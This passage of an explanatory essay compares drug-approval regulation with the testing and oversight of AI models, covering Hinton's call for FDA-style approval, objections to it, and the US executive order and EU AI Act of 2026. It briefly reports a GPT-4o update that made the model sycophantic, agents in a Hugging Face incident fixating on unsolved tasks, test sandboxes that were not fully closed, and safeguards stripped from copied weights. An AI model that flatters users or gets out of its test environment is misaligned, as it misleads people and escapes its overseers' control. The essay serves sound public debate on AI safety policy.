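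AI models also change after they pass their tests, far more often than approved drugs do. A company that alters an approved drug has to show that the old evidence still applies. Requiring a full set of new tests for every small update to an AI model would slow developers down a great deal, but an exemption for small updates would have covered the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

Another difference is what happens after a dangerous product is released. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison. *Certified Safe* describes how the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who tracked down the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died.

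OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in only about a day because the model ran on the company's own computers. But once thousands of people have copied a model's published weights, no inspector can collect the copies, and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards. Unlike drug approval, publishing weights can't be reversed, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before publication than before a hosted release.

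### Where AI is easier to test

In other respects, AI developers have an advantage over drug companies, mainly because they can test the product they plan to sell. The weights in an AI test can be an exact copy of the weights that customers will use. The kidney company has to start with mice and hope that people react the same way. Much of the trouble with TGN1412 and fialuridine came from species differences that nobody had noticed.

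The surroundings in a test may still differ from those in real use, as they did in OpenAI's deployment simulation. But engineers built those surroundings and can copy them, whereas nobody can remove the differences between species. The people who will use the office assistant are the only equally permanent difference between its tests and its real work.

Developers can also repeat a test under identical conditions. A patient can't both take a drug and not take it, so doctors compare averages across large groups of people who differ in age, diet and illness. A tester can stop the office assistant just before it decides on a £300 refund, copy everything, and run one copy with a reply from the manager and another without. Neither copy has any record of the other. If the copy with the reply grants the refund less often over many runs, the reply must be the reason.

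Large samples are also easier to collect for AI than for drugs. Suppose a fault occurs in 1% of cases and a company wants an 80% chance of noticing if some change doubles that rate. It needs about 2,300 cases with the change and 2,300 without. For a drug that means 4,600 patients, more than most Phase 3 trials enrol, whereas an AI developer could run 4,600 short conversations overnight. Even human attackers can be easy to find in large numbers if they enjoy the work. The physician's essay mentions Gandalf, an online game with more than a million sessions in which players try to trick an AI system. Most of the players are presumably hobbyists, so their failures are weak evidence that a professional criminal would fail too.

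Testers can also vary the conditions easily. They could run the assistant with broad or narrow permissions, on long or short tasks, with or without human approval, and with clear or ambiguous instructions. That makes 16 combinations, and 1,000 runs of each would show which conditions are dangerous together. A drug trial with 16 groups of 1,000 patients would be enormous, and doctors could not ethically run some of the groups. An AI developer can remove a model's safeguards and give it the password to a simulated bank, though the summer's incidents showed that this is safe only when the sandbox is really closed.

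No laboratory could have made fialuridine's slow damage to patients' livers appear sooner, but some slow AI tests can be sped up. In a simulated company, the clock can jump ahead whenever the assistant is waiting for a reply, so a month of office work might take a few hours. This doesn't speed up tests for slow effects on the people who use AI.

Finally, developers can examine a model more closely than doctors can examine a patient through occasional blood samples. They can record every number the model computes, change some of them, and see how its behaviour changes. The numbers are hard to interpret, though, and in 2024 Carpenter and Ezell still treated it as an open question whether researchers could learn anything useful about large models with the available methods. A model's written reasoning is easier to follow but can be misleading. Still, the agents' messages in the Hugging Face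 incident showed that they were preoccupied with the tasks no model had solved, and OpenAI learned far more about the cause from those messages than a toxicologist learns from a failed liver.

AI developers spend surprisingly little on testing. The physician's essay estimates that quality and safety work takes up 50–90% of the cost of developing a drug, compared with a low single-digit percentage of the cost of an AI model. Both figures are rough, because the first includes failed candidates and trials of whether drugs work, and the second relies on unnamed insiders. Cheap AI tests could explain part of the gap, but they also make the low spending harder to excuse, since a developer that spent 3% of its budget on testing could double its testing for another 3%.

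### The case for a veto

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, called in October 2026 for an approval system like the FDA's. He said on a podcast that AI companies should have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before releasing it. He noted that drug companies spend about a billion dollars on this and said AI should face at least the same requirement, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (凤凰网, 2026).

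Hinton doesn't want to stop AI. In 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the interview, he compares regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake. He wants developers to have to show that a powerful model is safe enough before release, instead of leaving the public to discover that it isn't. He guessed that only a year or two might remain to prepare, because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors.

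A veto could also improve the tests. A company deciding alone will stop testing when it expects more profit from a launch than from another month of checks. A regulator will usually want more evidence, so the company has to keep testing. The company also has a reason to behave well, because it will soon need approval for another product. Carpenter and Ezell see this combination of required tests and a veto as the core of the FDA's power, though they take no position on whether AI should have such a system.

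The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, similarly argues that rich companies can treat fines as a running cost but can't sell a product that a regulator keeps off the market. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that the FDA made drug companies find out how their own products worked, because they needed that evidence to sell them.

AI Now nevertheless declines to recommend an FDA for AI. It thinks the agency's methods suit finished applications much better than the general models underneath, because a regulator can check whether a medical chatbot helps patients but can't list everything a general model might do. The FDA is already facing the easier version of this problem. It received hundreds of comments on how to handle generative AI in medical devices, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

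AI Now also points out that the FDA judges both whether a drug is safe and whether it works. Hinton's proposal, as these reports describe it, is mainly about safety. No drug is perfectly safe, and the FDA approves very toxic cancer drugs because the alternative is worse. A regulator that looked only at an AI model's risks would have no principled way to decide how much risk to accept.

### The case against

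Delaying approval can also lead to deaths. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but not for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed when an approved drug kills someone, but hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting, so the agency leans towards delay. Delaying an AI model could hold up progress in medicine, cybersecurity and many other fields at once.

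That is a serious argument, and another case where false alarms are harder to see than false passes. The article is less convincing when it compares the 10–15 years a drug takes to develop with the 10–15 months an AI model stays in use. Most of a drug's development time is spent on research and trials rather than waiting for officials, and an AI test doesn't have to wait for a disease to run its course. How long approval would delay a model depends on which tests the regulator required, which nobody has settled.

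The article also warns that approval would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and delays. The leading developers could meet a billion-dollar requirement on Hinton's scale, but a university laboratory could not. *Certified Safe* would spare small developers by covering only models above a high computing threshold, but that threshold would have to rise as computing gets cheaper. The article's last objection is that AI models produce speech, and American courts are very reluctant to let the government require permission to speak.

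The Cato Institute fears regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer their regulator. It also fears political favouritism, because an agency that could block any model could punish companies the government dislikes. AI Now shares some of these worries, since company fees help pay for the FDA's reviews and staff move between the agency and the industry. Hassabis's alternative, a watchdog staffed by technical experts and answerable to the US government, would also get its money from the industry, so it would have the same weakness.

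### What the US and the EU have done

Neither government has adopted drug-style approval. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering having advanced models released only once they had been "proven safe", as drugs are. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is much milder. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials must develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

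Under the executive order, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the Washington consultancy BGR. The FDA also has 30 days to review a company's plan for a drug's first human trial, but it can stop the trial during that time. The order gives the government no power to stop a release, and one clause states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or clearance.

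Ten days after the signing, the government used export controls to halt access to Fable 5 anyway. Cato calls the result a "licensing system in disguise", with fewer protections than an open one because the company had no published standard to meet and no formal way to appeal. Cato therefore wants Congress to write clear, limited rules, although it opposes FDA-style approval. In approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, the tests supply the reasons for the veto. In June 2026, the tests in the United States were voluntary, and the government improvised a veto that had no public connection to them.

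The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

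| | US drug approval | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company test? | Yes | No | Yes, if the model poses systemic risk |
| Does it need permission to release? | Yes | No | No |
| When can the government step in? | Before human trials, before sale and afterwards | The order gives no power to block a release | Mainly after the model is on the market |
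| Which dangers count? | Any harm to patients, weighed against the benefit | Hacking | Large-scale risks of many kinds |

The EU therefore requires tests and can remove models from the market, but developers don't need approval before release. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

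American drug law started from a similar position. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs already on the market and remove bad ones. Companies did not have to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug until 1938, after the deaths from Massengill's medicine, or proof that it worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell find this history somewhat encouraging because regulators learned from weaker rules how to write better ones. They also see a danger in waiting for such lessons with AI, since the worst harms might leave no good way to recover and try again.
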